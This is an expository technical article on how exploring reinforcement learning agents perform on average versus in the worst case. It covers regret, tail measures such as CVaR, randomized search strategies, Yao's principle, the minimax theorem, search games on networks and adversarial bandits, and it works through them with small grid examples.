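# Worst-case and average-case performance of learned agents that explore unknown environments

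## What an exploring agent is and how its average and worst case are measured

An exploring agent is a learned system that acts in an unfamiliar environment and chooses each action based on what it has observed there so far. Such agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Developers usually train and score them on average performance over many environments. An agent with a good average can still do very badly in a few of those environments, and someone who knows how it behaves can pick those few. The gap between average and worst-case performance depends a good deal on how it is measured, and "worst case" has at least three meanings.

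*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small example. An agent starts in the lower left corner of a five-by-five grid, and one of the other 24 cells hides a treasure. At each step the agent moves left, right, up or down, and learns only its new position and its reward, which is 1 if it has reached the treasure and −0.1 otherwise. The first run ends when the agent finds the treasure, or after 25 steps. The agent then returns to the corner for a second run, with the treasure in the same place. A competent agent searches in the first run and goes straight to the treasure in the second.

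The search is exploration, and the direct walk is exploitation of what the search found. In the grid, exploitation follows exploration, but often the two compete for the same steps. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of racing tracks that differ in how slippery they are. The driving agent has to find out how slippery its track is while it is being timed.

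### How a network learns to explore

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that fix its behavior, over many attempts at one task. Even for a task as simple as walking to an unknown point on a circle, a standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions, according to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023). Meta-reinforcement learning does most of the training in an earlier stage. An outer loop draws one task after another, lets the network make several attempts at each, and adjusts the weights so that the network adapts faster. The adaptation within a single task is the inner loop. The survey's example is a robot chef that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly find the pots and spices in a new one.

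After training, the network can learn about the new kitchen even while its weights stay fixed. In RL², the network receives its current state, previous action and previous reward at every step, and uses them to update an internal memory. This memory carries over between attempts and is reset only when the environment changes. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can manage without summarizing its history in a memory, because it can read the whole record before each action. In the grid, every position and reward is added to the transformer's input. When the second run begins, that input includes the position where the reward of 1 appeared, and the transformer uses it to choose a direct path there without any change to its weights.

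Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and they only partly understand what the network computes. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a set of transformer weights by hand. With these weights, the transformer estimates how much reward a way of acting will bring, and its estimates become more accurate as the record grows. A network that learns its own weights may compute something else. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks modeled on rodent behavior and found that its strategy matched neither of the standard families of algorithms. The network stored intermediate results in its memory and retrieved them when it made a decision.

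The habits an agent learns this way suit the environments it trained on. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that meta-reinforcement learning can approach the best balance of exploration and exploitation for the training distribution. If most training treasures lay in the bottom rows, an agent would usually find treasure sooner by searching there first, but it would take longer when the treasure lay at the top.

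### Average, worst case and regret

Some notation makes this exact. The environment family $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, here the 24 grids. The prior $p(e)$ is the probability of drawing environment $e$ from the family. The seed $s$ is the random input that settles the agent's own random choices in one run through an environment. The return $R(\pi,e,s)$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ collects in environment $e$ with seed $s$, and $V(\pi,e)=\mathbb{E}_s[R(\pi,e,s)]$ is its expected value over seeds. Average-case and worst-case performance are then

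$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}p(e)\,V(\pi,e),\qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}V(\pi,e).$$

The second formula does not include the prior, so every environment in the family counts fully towards the worst case, however rarely it occurs.

One possible agent always sweeps the grid row by row, moving right along the bottom, up one cell, back to the left, and so on. It reaches the upper right corner last, on step 24. If the treasure is there, the first run has 23 penalties and one reward, for a return of −1.3. The second run takes eight steps and returns 0.3, so the return over both runs is −1.0. If the treasure is next to the start, on the agent's path, the return over both runs is 2. If all 24 cells are equally likely to hold the treasure, the average is about 0.53.

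Part of that poor result in the corner is nobody's fault, since the corner is far away. Regret removes this part. It is the shortfall from $V^*(e)$, the best return possible for someone who knew the environment:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,e)=V^*(e)-V(\pi,e).$$

Someone who knew the treasure was in the upper right corner would collect 0.6, so the sweeping agent's regret there is 1.6. With the treasure in the upper left corner, the agent collects −0.2 when it could have collected 1.4, so its regret is also 1.6, even though its returns in the two environments are very different.

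Regret also has an average, $\sum_e p(e)\,\text{Regret}(\pi,e)$, and a worst case, $\max_e\text{Regret}(\pi,e)$. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent with the best average over the prior is generally not the one with the lowest regret in the worst environment.

### Measures between the mean and the minimum

The minimum is a severe standard, and it is useless for telling good agents from bad ones when they all have the same worst case. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical treatments in which a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable.

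One milder measure is a low percentile. The quantile $q_\alpha$ is the value that $V(\pi,e)$ reaches or falls below with probability $\alpha$ when the prior selects the environment. In two of their other tasks, von Oswald and colleagues report the 95th percentile of performance in this spirit, as a stand-in for inputs that an opponent might choose. The alternative is the mean of everything at or below the quantile, which the literature calls conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

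$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\left[V(\pi,e)\mid V(\pi,e)\le q_\alpha\right].$$

With $\alpha=1$ the tail mean is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the minimum. For the sweeping agent and the worst eighth of the environments, three cells out of 24, the quantile is −0.6 and the tail mean is −0.8. If the return in the upper right corner fell from −1.0 to −100, the tail mean would drop to about −34, but the quantile would stay at −0.6 because it marks only where the tail begins. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also reports tail means for language models, using the worst quarter and the worst eighth, together with a ratio of tail performance to average performance across prompts.

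Unlike the minimum, both measures depend on the prior. An environment with a one-in-a-million probability barely affects a fifth percentile.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Greenberg and colleagues average the returns from the runs in each task, then look for the worst tasks. In earlier work on CVaR in ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers looked for the worst single runs. This choice can change which of two agents scores better, as the following invented returns show.

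| | Agent A, seed 1 | Agent A, seed 2 | Agent B, seed 1 | Agent B, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Environment 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Environment 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

If all environments and seeds are equally likely, agent A has the better average, about 6.7 against 5.7. "Worst case" may then refer to any of three quantities:

- The worst environment, averaged over seeds, is $\min_e\mathbb{E}_s[R(\pi,e,s)]$. Agent B is ahead, with 5 (in environment 2) against 2 for agent A (in environment 3).
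- The worst seed in a given environment is $\min_s R(\pi,e,s)$ with $e$ held fixed. Agent A is ahead in environment 1, by 10 to 3, and agent B in environment 3, by 4 to 2.
- The worst pair of environment and seed is $\min_{e,s}R(\pi,e,s)$. Agent A is ahead, by 2 to 1.

Worst-case performance as defined above, $J_{\text{worst}}$, is the agent's performance in the worst environment, averaged over seeds. It suits an operator who runs the agent many times, because good runs can offset bad ones. It is less useful to a patient whose treatment comes from a single run, and who may care more about the worst pair of environment and seed.

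Some researchers regard variation between runs as a defect in itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}$, and score consistency as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They cite aviation, where regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. But agent B leads in the worst environment because it varies between seeds, so that no environment is bad for it under both. Anyone who wants both repeatable behavior and good performance in the worst environment may have to trade some of one for the other.

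### Randomized agents and imagined opponents

Agent A is deterministic, so in a given environment it does the same thing whatever the seed. Agent B is randomized. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones. It helps to think of agent B this way, as a mixture of deterministic agents from which each seed selects one.

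Choosing randomly among strategies raises worst-case performance only if the strategies fail in different places. Suppose the sweeping agent tosses a coin to choose between sweeping by rows and by columns. The treasure in the upper left corner becomes easier to find on average, because the sweep by columns reaches it on step 4. But both sweeps end in the upper right corner, so the worst-case return remains −1.0.

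Computer scientists often frame such questions using an adversary who selects the environment. *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) explains that it matters whether the adversary can see the outcomes of the agent's random choices. An oblivious adversary knows the agent's full strategy but must choose the environment before the seed is drawn. In the grid, this adversary hides the treasure in the cell that the agent takes longest to find on average. An adaptive adversary can respond to the random choices as they happen, and could keep moving the treasure to a cell the agent has not yet visited. Against this adversary, a random order of search is no better than a fixed one. The two adversaries are equally powerful against a deterministic agent, because an adversary who knows the strategy can predict every move.

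Regret also becomes harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary. The usual definition replaces the agent's actions with better ones but keeps the adversary's responses fixed, even though different actions would have provoked different responses. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which the agent's first action determines all its later losses. An agent that chooses badly in the first round loses in every later round, yet its regret by the usual definition is zero because no later action would have changed those losses.

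In most of this work the adversary is a way to describe the worst case, not a real opponent. Ben-David and colleagues introduce one because they require good performance on every possible input, which amounts to assuming that an adversary chose the input. Achieving a certain expected return against an oblivious adversary means achieving at least that much in every environment of the family. The guarantee therefore holds under any prior over the family, including an unknown one.

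The gap between average and worst case matters for safety because bad environments also turn up without anyone choosing them. Take a family of 1,000 equally likely environments. A reckless agent collects 10 in all but one of them and −500 in the last, where it breaks something expensive. A cautious agent collects 9 everywhere. The reckless agent has the better average, 9.49 against 9, and the better fifth percentile. The cautious agent comes out ahead only on a measure that focuses on the worst outcomes, such as the mean over the worst eighth of environments, which is 5.92 for the reckless agent and 9 for the cautious one. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, and give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. An exploring agent can also cause harm through exploration itself.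 Beck and colleagues note that a robot chef learning its way around a customer's home may risk damaging the kitchen with every action.

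## Mathematical evidence from search problems

A randomized agent can greatly improve its worst case without any loss on average. A four-by-four grid, slightly smaller than the one von Oswald and colleagues use, is enough to show this. The agent starts in the corner cell (0, 0), and one of the other 15 cells holds a treasure, which the agent can recognize only by stepping onto it. A closed tour of the grid can enter every cell exactly once and end where it began. The table gives the step on which one such tour reaches each cell.

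| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| y = 2 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| y = 1 | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| y = 0 | start | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent that always walks the tour this way needs between 1 and 15 steps. If the treasure is equally likely to be in any of the 15 cells, the average is 8. The worst cell is (0, 1), next to the start, because the agent reaches it last.

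A second agent tosses a coin and walks the same tour either forwards or backwards. If the forward tour reaches a cell on step $k$, the backward tour reaches it on step $16-k$, so the expected number of steps is

$$\frac{k+(16-k)}{2}=8$$

for every cell. The average is still 8, but the worst case has dropped from 15 to 8. With the rewards of the treasure grid, a run of $T$ steps returns $1.1-0.1T$, so the worst-case expected return rises from −0.4 to 0.3.

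No strategy has a worst-case expected search time below 8 steps. An agent enters at most one new cell per step, so it first visits the 15 cells on 15 different steps, and those step numbers add up to at least $1+2+\dots+15=120$. A randomized agent is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its expected first-visit times for the 15 cells also add up to at least 120. Their average is therefore at least 8, and so is the largest of them.

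The same reasoning applies to any map with a closed tour that enters each of its $n$ cells once. The coin toss gives an expected $n/2$ steps wherever the target is, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expectation. With 1,000 cells, randomizing reduces the worst case from 999 steps to an expected 500, a factor of almost 2. The improvement is less than a factor of 2 on all such maps.

The five-by-five grid narrowly fails the condition, because no closed tour enters each of its 25 cells exactly once. If the cells are colored like a chessboard, every step changes color, so a closed tour must have an even number of steps. A closed walk of 26 steps can cover the grid by entering one cell twice. An agent that chooses the direction of this walk by a coin toss finds the treasure in at most 13 expected steps, wherever it is. The row-by-row sweep takes 24 steps to reach its worst cell, and the argument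 from sums gives a lower bound of 12.5 expected steps.

### Why average reward gives no reason to randomize

Both agents average 8 on the small grid when all cells are equally likely, so this average cannot distinguish them. More generally, for any fixed prior, some deterministic agent does at least as well on average as any randomized one. Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977, relies on this fact.

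The proof is short. Let $T(a,e)$ be the number of steps that deterministic agent $a$ needs in environment $e$, and suppose there are finitely many of each. A randomized agent uses deterministic agent $a$ with probability $q(a)$. Its average under the prior $p$ is

$$\sum_e p(e)\sum_a q(a)\,T(a,e)=\sum_a q(a)\left[\sum_e p(e)\,T(a,e)\right].$$

The bracketed term on the right is the average of a single deterministic agent. The randomized agent's average is a weighted mean of such averages, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. At least one deterministic agent in the mixture therefore has an average no higher than the randomized agent's.

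A further step connects this to the worst case. Whatever the prior, an agent needs at least as many steps in its worst environment as it does on average. Together, the two steps give

$$\min_a\sum_e p(e)\,T(a,e)\;\le\;\max_e\sum_a q(a)\,T(a,e)$$

for every prior $p$ and every randomized agent $q$. Computer scientists mostly use the inequality to prove limits. They pick a prior, work out how well deterministic agents can do under it, and conclude that no randomized agent has a better worst case. The sum of 120 was such a proof, with equal probabilities as the prior.

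Training an exploring agent to maximize average return over a fixed prior therefore does not reward randomizing. Sometimes, as with the coin toss above, it does not penalize randomizing either, and whether the agent randomizes then depends on incidental details of training.

The principle compares a randomized agent with deterministic agents that can remember as much as they need, a condition that matters for learned agents. Suppose an agent without memory stands in a corridor with a treasure at one end, and every spot looks the same to it. If the agent is deterministic, it always goes left or always goes right, so half the time it never finds the treasure. If it tosses a coin at every step to choose its direction, it eventually reaches both ends. Randomness makes up for the missing memory here and improves even average performance. A network that can read its whole history needs randomness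 much less for this purpose.

### The hardest prior

With the best randomized agent and the hardest prior, the two sides of the inequality are equal:

$$\min_q\max_e\sum_a q(a)\,T(a,e)=\max_p\min_a\sum_e p(e)\,T(a,e).$$

This is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the grid, a searcher wants few steps and a hider wants many. On the left, the searcher commits to a randomized agent and the hider then picks the worst cell, as an oblivious adversary would. On the right, the hider commits to a prior and the searcher then picks the best agent for it. By the theorem, neither player is worse off for committing first if they may randomize. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is 8 in the four-by-four grid.

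The inequality already shows that the right side cannot exceed the left. The other half of the proof is geometric. Each randomized agent corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected steps in each environment. The point for a mixture of two agents lies on the straight line between their points, so the points of all agents form a convex set. Let $v$ be the lowest worst case that any agent achieves. No agent's point has all its coordinates below $v$. The points that do form a second convex set, and because the two sets do not overlap, a flat surface can separate them. The tilt of that surface gives each axis a weight, and no weight is negative, because the region below $v$ extends downwards without limit along every axis. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights form a prior under which every agent needs at least $v$ steps on average.

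It follows that an agent with the best possible worst case is also among the best on average under the hardest prior. Ordinary training on that prior can still fail to produce a robust agent, because many agents tie for the best average and the robust ones can't be identified by their average score. In the four-by-four grid, for example, the hardest prior is equal probabilities. The agent that always walks the tour forwards has the best possible average under that prior, but its worst case is 15.

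### What protection costs when the prior is uneven

The coin toss does not increase the average number of steps when all cells are equally likely. Suppose instead that the treasure is in (1, 0), the first cell of the tour, with probability 0.9, and that the other 14 cells share the remaining 0.1 equally. An agent that always walks the tour forwards now takes $0.9\times1+0.1\times8.5=1.75$ steps on average, the lowest average possible, and its worst case is still 15 steps. An agent that tosses the coin takes 8 steps on average, because half the time it visits the most likely cell last.

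A better compromise is to look in the likely cell first on either coin result. On heads, the agent walks the tour forwards. On tails, it steps into (1, 0), returns to the start and walks the tour backwards. The detour takes two steps, so on tails the agent reaches the $k$-th cell on step $18-k$. For every cell but the first, the expected time is $(k+18-k)/2=9$, and the average is $0.9\times1+0.1\times9=1.8$.

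| Strategy | Average steps | Expected steps for the worst cell | Longest single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forwards | 1.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Coin toss for direction | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Likely cell first, then coin toss | 1.8 | 9 | 16 |

Randomizing can lower the worst case by at most seven steps, from 15 to 8. Lowering it from 15 to 9 adds a twentieth of a step to the average, but lowering it from 9 to 8 adds more than six steps. The last increase is large for any agent because the expected times for the 15 cells add up to at least 120. An agent with a worst case of 8 must therefore need exactly 8 expected steps for every cell, including the one that almost always holds the treasure.

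A trade-off between average and worst case therefore appears once the prior is uneven, but most of the protection can be very cheap. Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024), in *Search Games with Predictions*, worked out the exact trade-off for a searcher who opens boxes one at a time and has a hint about which of them to try. They measure each strategy twice, by its worst expected time if the hint is correct, $c$, and by its worst expected time if the hint may be wrong, $r$. For 15 boxes that each take one step to open, and a hint that names one of them, the best achievable pairs lie on the line

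$$c+14r=120,\qquad 1\le c\le 8.$$

At one end of the line, the searcher opens the hinted box first and the others in random order, so that $c=1$ and $r=8.5$. If the hinted box holds the object with probability 0.9, the average is again 1.75. With boxes, a searcher can therefore reduce the worst case from 15 to 8.5 without raising the average. The grid requires slightly more search effort because the searcher has to walk back. Beyond this point, the trade-off with boxes is like the one in the grid, and cutting $r$ from 8.5 to 8 raises $c$ from 1 to 8.

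Protecting against a wrong hint requires more extra looks when a single look can miss the object. In a variant by Angelopoulos and colleagues, each look into the right box finds the object only with a fixed probability. Suppose there are two boxes, the probability is one half, and a hint names one of the boxes. A searcher who ignores the hint and alternates between the boxes, starting with one at random, needs 3.5 looks on average wherever the object is. A searcher who looks once in the hinted box and then alternates, starting with the other box, needs an average of 3 looks if the hint is correct and 4 if it is wrong. Starting with two looks in the hinted box changes these averages to 2.5 and 5, and starting with three changes them to 2.25 and 6. Each additional initial look saves half as much as the one before if the hint is correct, but always adds one look to the worst-case average. A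 searcher who trusts the hint completely needs 2 looks on average if it is correct, but never finds the object if it is wrong.

### Search games on networks

Mathematicians have studied such problems as search games for decades. Garrec and Scarsini (2019), in *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Stochastic Network*, trace the game with a motionless hider to Rufus Isaacs in 1965. Shmuel Gal later set it on networks of corridors. The searcher starts at a fixed point and moves at constant speed, and the hider may be anywhere along a corridor. The grid game differs slightly because the treasure can only be in a cell, so the searcher need not walk every connection. Kikuta (2004) studied a game closer to the grid game, in which the hider picks any point of a graph except the start, and both moving and looking count against the searcher.

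A searcher in a network of corridors can also use a coin toss, by finding the shortest closed walk that covers every corridor, called a Chinese postman tour, and walking it in a random direction. *On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour* (Lidbetter, 2015) explains why, at unit speed, the expected time to reach any point is at most half the tour's length $L$. If the tour reaches a point at time $t$, the reversed tour reaches it no later than $L-t$, so the average of the two times is at most $L/2$.

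Whether another strategy can beat $L/2$ depends on the shape of the network. Gal showed that none can if the network is a tree (a network with no loops) or if the searcher can tour it by walking each corridor exactly once. Reijnierse and Potters found a similar result in 1993 for a class called weakly cyclic networks. Gal then showed in *On the optimality of a simple strategy for searching graphs* (2000) that the random-direction strategy is optimal if and only if the network consists of parts that the searcher can tour without repetition, connected like the branches of a tree. Alpern (2011), in *A new approach to Gal’s theory of search games*, calls a network simply searchable if its value is half its touring time.

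Trees also show that equal probabilities are not always the hardest prior. Suppose two dead-end corridors, of lengths 1 and 3, lead away from the start. The hider's best strategy is to hide at the far end of a corridor, choosing the long one with probability 3/4, in proportion to its length. A searcher who tries the short corridor first then needs 1 unit of time with probability 1/4 and 5 units otherwise, or 4 on average. Trying the long corridor first takes 3 units with probability 3/4 and 7 otherwise, which is also 4 on average. The searcher can guarantee an average of at most 4 by tossing a fair coin to decide which corridor to try first.

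Even a simple network can fall outside Gal's class. One example is two points joined by three separate corridors, each of length 1. The shortest tour has length 4, because the searcher has to walk one corridor twice, so walking it in a random direction guarantees an expected search time of at most 2. The best strategy guarantees $(4+\ln 2)/3$, or about 1.564, but it mixes infinitely many routes, and Lidbetter considers it impractical. In general, finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

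Lidbetter proved that the simple strategy's worst case is at most 4/3 of the best possible. The proof separates the corridors that offer no way around, with total length $\mu_1$, from the rest, with total length $\mu_2$. No strategy can guarantee less than $\mu_1+\tfrac12\mu_2$, and some tour always has a half-length of at most $\mu_1+\tfrac23\mu_2$. The ratio of these bounds cannot exceed 4/3. A learned agent could therefore get most of the benefit of randomizing from one coin toss and a good route, without discovering the complicated optimal strategy.

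### Searching without a map

In these games the searcher knows the map but not where the hider is, whereas an exploring agent may know neither. *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) reviews results for searchers who don't know the map. Tarry's nineteenth-century method for getting through unknown mazes never uses any corridor more than twice. In 1990 Gal and Anderson randomized it, and their version finds the exit in an expected time of at most the total length of the corridors, which is again half the deterministic method's guarantee.

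Bloch and colleagues also analyze a game in which the hider designs the network, with a limited number of connections, and wants to keep the treasure both close to the entrance and hard to find. If the hider has only enough connections to build a tree, the seeker does best with a randomized depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before backing up to the last unexplored turning. The hider responds with a single path that ends in a cluster of dead ends. Depth-first search becomes less effective once the hider has enough connections to add a loop, so loops can serve as decoys.

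An agent can also have a poor worst case because it is greedy. A natural rule for exploring is to always go to the nearest unvisited place, and engineers have used this rule on real robots. *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig, 1998) proves that the rule does not minimize the longest possible journey to a goal. The robot in this analysis knows its location and can see which places neighbor it, but must visit a place to learn whether it is the goal.

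Koenig constructed maps that make such a robot travel back and forth. A long stem has side branches of several lengths, and each branch ends in a single unvisited place. The short branches are close together and the long ones far apart. On its first pass, the robot walks the stem and goes around the branches without entering the places at their ends. On the way back it visits the ends of the shortest branches, then it turns around and visits those of the next length, and so on. It walks the whole stem once for the first pass and once for each branch length. The smallest such map has 80 places, and the robot can need 207 moves if it breaks ties between equally near places unluckily. Depth-first search needs fewer than 160 moves because it crosses each connection at most twice.

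On some maps with $n$ places, the journey under the nearest-place rule grows at least as fast as $n\log n/\log\log n$, while that of depth-first search grows only in proportion to $n$. Koenig describes this growth as barely more than proportional, and it is unclear how often realistic maps produce it. The nearest-place rule also has practical advantages, since it can use rough knowledge about where the goal is, and a robot can interrupt it to recharge and then resume from the charging station. But depth-first search is deterministic too, so an agent can sometimes improve its worst case by planning its route better, without any randomness.

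### When the coin toss stops helping

The 8-step guarantee holds only if the hider chooses a cell before the coin lands. An adaptive adversary who sees heads can put the treasure in (0, 1), which the forward tour reaches last, and one who sees tails can put it in (1, 0). Either way the agent needs 15 steps, the same as without a coin. Other ways of randomizing do no better against such an adversary, because every route needs at least 15 steps to enter 15 cells.

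A similar result holds for online algorithms in general, which have to act before they know what is coming. Ben-David and colleagues proved that deterministic algorithms can efficiently imitate randomized ones when the adversary is adaptive. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) states the consequence for the strongest of the usual adversaries, which sees all the random choices and can plan its own best response in hindsight. If a randomized algorithm stays within some multiple of the best possible result against this adversary, a deterministic algorithm can achieve the same multiple. The paper also identifies an exception in distributed systems, where several machines act without full knowledge of one another.

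The protection therefore depends on keeping a deployed agent's seed secret and drawing a new one for every run. Researchers often fix the seed to make an experiment repeatable, but an agent that uses the same seed for every run is deterministic, so an opponent who has watched one run knows where it will look last.

Even against an oblivious adversary, the guarantee concerns an average over many runs. With the treasure in (1, 0), right next to the start, the coin-tossing agent needs 1 step in half of its runs and 15 in the other half. Over 100 runs with fresh tosses, the average will usually be between about 6.6 and 9.4. An unlucky run takes as long as the deterministic agent needs when the treasure is in its worst cell. The compromise for the uneven prior can take 16 steps because of the detour.

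*Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies how quickly the benefit of randomizing disappears as unlucky runs count for more. It scores an algorithm by the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of its cost, which is the mean cost over the worst fraction of runs. The runs differ by random seed, not by environment. Scoring this way amounts to giving the adversary limited control over the algorithm's random choices. The adversary has no control when all runs count and full control when only the worst run counts, in which case a deterministic algorithm is optimal.

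In between, the benefit of randomizing depends on the problem. In one example, a skier can rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. Renting until the rent adds up to the purchase price, and then buying, costs at most twice what someone who knew the length of the season would pay. Buying at a random time lowers this multiple to about 1.58 in expectation. If the skier can buy at any instant, randomizing keeps some advantage however small the fraction of worst runs the score covers, although the advantage shrinks very fast. If the skier can buy only at the start of a day, the advantage disappears below a certain fraction. In another example, a trader sees prices one at a time and must decide when to sell, and randomizing stops helping once the score covers only the worst half of the runs.

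The coin toss in the grid loses its advantage at the same point, because with the treasure in (1, 0), the mean over the unluckier half of the runs is 15. *Risk-Sensitive Online Selection with Bounded Adaptivity* (2025) notes that researchers still know much less about how randomized algorithms perform in unlucky runs than about their expected performance.

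## Mathematical evidence on regret

In the four-by-four grid, an agent with the best possible average can have a worst case almost twice as bad as the best achievable worst case. Other environment families allow far larger gaps. The prior still limits these gaps, because an agent that fails badly in a common environment cannot have the best average.

### How badly the best agent on average can fail

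Let $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ be the agent with the lowest average regret under the prior $p$. It also has the highest average return, since the two averages always add up to $\sum_e p(e)V^*(e)$, which is the same for every agent. Let $\hat\pi$ be any agent at all, and let $C$ be its regret in its worst environment. Then for every environment $e$,

$$p(e)\,\text{Regret}(\pi_{\text{avg}},e)\;\le\;\sum_{e'}p(e')\,\text{Regret}(\pi_{\text{avg}},e')\;\le\;\sum_{e'}p(e')\,\text{Regret}(\hat\pi,e')\;\le\;C,$$

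$$\text{and therefore}\qquad\text{Regret}(\pi_{\text{avg}},e)\le\frac{C}{p(e)}.$$

The first inequality drops the terms for all other environments, which is valid because regret is never negative. The second holds because $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ has the lowest average regret, and the third because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The bound is tightest when $\hat\pi$ has the smallest possible worst-case regret, which is what minimax regret training tries to achieve.

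This rarity bound means that the average-optimal agent's regret in an environment with probability 0.001 is at most 1,000 times the best achievable worst-case regret. With $M$ equally likely environments, the factor is $M$. Chen, Hu and colleagues proved this factor in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) for robots that train in simulators with randomly varied physics. Mutti and Tamar state it for meta-reinforcement learning and credit the earlier paper.

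The reckless and cautious agents described earlier come within a factor of two of the bound. Suppose 10 is the best possible return in each of their 1,000 environments. The cautious agent always collects 9, so its regret is 1 everywhere, and the bound allows the average-optimal agent a regret of up to 1,000. The reckless agent has a regret of 510 in the environment where it collects −500. If its return there fell to −990, its regret would be 1,000 and its average return would equal the cautious agent's. No smaller factor would therefore hold for all families.

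In other families the bound is very loose. The coin-tossing agent in the four-by-four grid has a worst-case regret of 7 steps, because it takes 8 steps on average to reach a cell one step from the start. With 15 possible cells, the bound allows an average-optimal agent a regret of 105 steps. The agent that always walks the tour forwards has a worst-case regret of 14 steps.

The bound also weakens as the family grows, and it sets no limit when a property such as friction varies continuously, because each exact value then has probability zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that similar environments give the agent similar results. Applied to a group of environments, the proof above shows that the agent's average regret within the group is at most $C$ divided by the group's total probability. Suppose friction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, some agent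 has a regret of at most 1 in every environment, and the average-optimal agent's regret changes by at most 5 when friction changes by 0.1 or less. Friction values between 0.4 and 0.6 have a total probability of 0.2, so the average-optimal agent's average regret among them is at most 1/0.2 = 5, and its regret at exactly 0.5 is at most 5 + 5 = 10. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption of similar results, the average-optimal agent's regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

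### What the bound gives over long runs

A factor of $M$ matters less if some agent has a very small $C$. Chen and colleagues consider runs of $H$ steps with limited reward per step, so that regret can be at most proportional to $H$. They construct an agent that learns about its environment efficiently, and whose regret in every environment of the family grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$. The rarity bound then carries this guarantee over to the average-optimal agent, at the price of the factor $M$. The resulting bound is proportional to

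$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

where $D$ limits the expected time the agent needs to get from any state to any other. Regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero in long runs, provided that the agent has a memory with which to work out where it is.

However, even with $D=1$, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, this bound is smaller than $H$ only if $H$ exceeds $M^3$, which is a million steps for 100 environments. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, since Chen and colleagues also prove that any agent has a regret of order at least $\sqrt{DMH}$ in some environment of some family.

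The condition that the agent can always get from one state to another is essential. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, with a reward of 1 per step behind one and nothing behind the other. An agent that always takes the left door has a regret of $H$ if the reward is on the right. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to $H/2$ in both environments, and no agent can guarantee less, because the first choice is final. The factor of 2 that the rarity bound allows for two environments is exact here, and a longer run doesn't reduce it. An agent that can break something irreplaceable while exploring faces a similar problem.

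Where mistakes are reversible, $C$ depends on how quickly an agent can identify its environment. If every pair of environments differs clearly in what happens after at least one action in one state, regret can grow with a power of $\log H$ instead of $\sqrt{H}$. Mutti and Tamar prove that under this condition alone, regret must still grow at least in proportion to $M$, because the agent may have to rule out the candidates one by one. Regret can grow much more slowly if single tests eliminate many candidates. For example, ten tests that each halve the list are enough to identify one of 1,000 environments. In an example from Mutti and Tamar, an agent that must cross unknown terrain in the dark can first light a torch to see which terrain it is. Such structure directly helps an agent designed for the worst case. It also helps the average-optimal agent, but that agent's guarantee still includes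 the factor $1/p$.

### Slot machines with an opponent

The multi-armed bandit problem is the simplest setting in which researchers study regret. A gambler faces $K$ slot machines, or arms, and plays one of them in each of $T$ rounds. The gambler sees only the reward of the arm played, so learning about an unfamiliar arm means giving up a round on one that seems better.

In the classic bandit problem, each arm's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) dropped this assumption in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* and let an adversary fill in a table with a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm in every round. Their motivating example is a computer that repeatedly chooses a route for sending data through a network whose delays may follow no stable pattern.

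Regret in this problem is the shortfall from the best single arm, played in every round. This standard is weaker than switching to the best arm in each round, which no agent could match without knowing the whole table. An agent that switches arms at the right moments can therefore do better than any single arm played throughout. Its regret is then negative, so the proof of the rarity bound does not apply.

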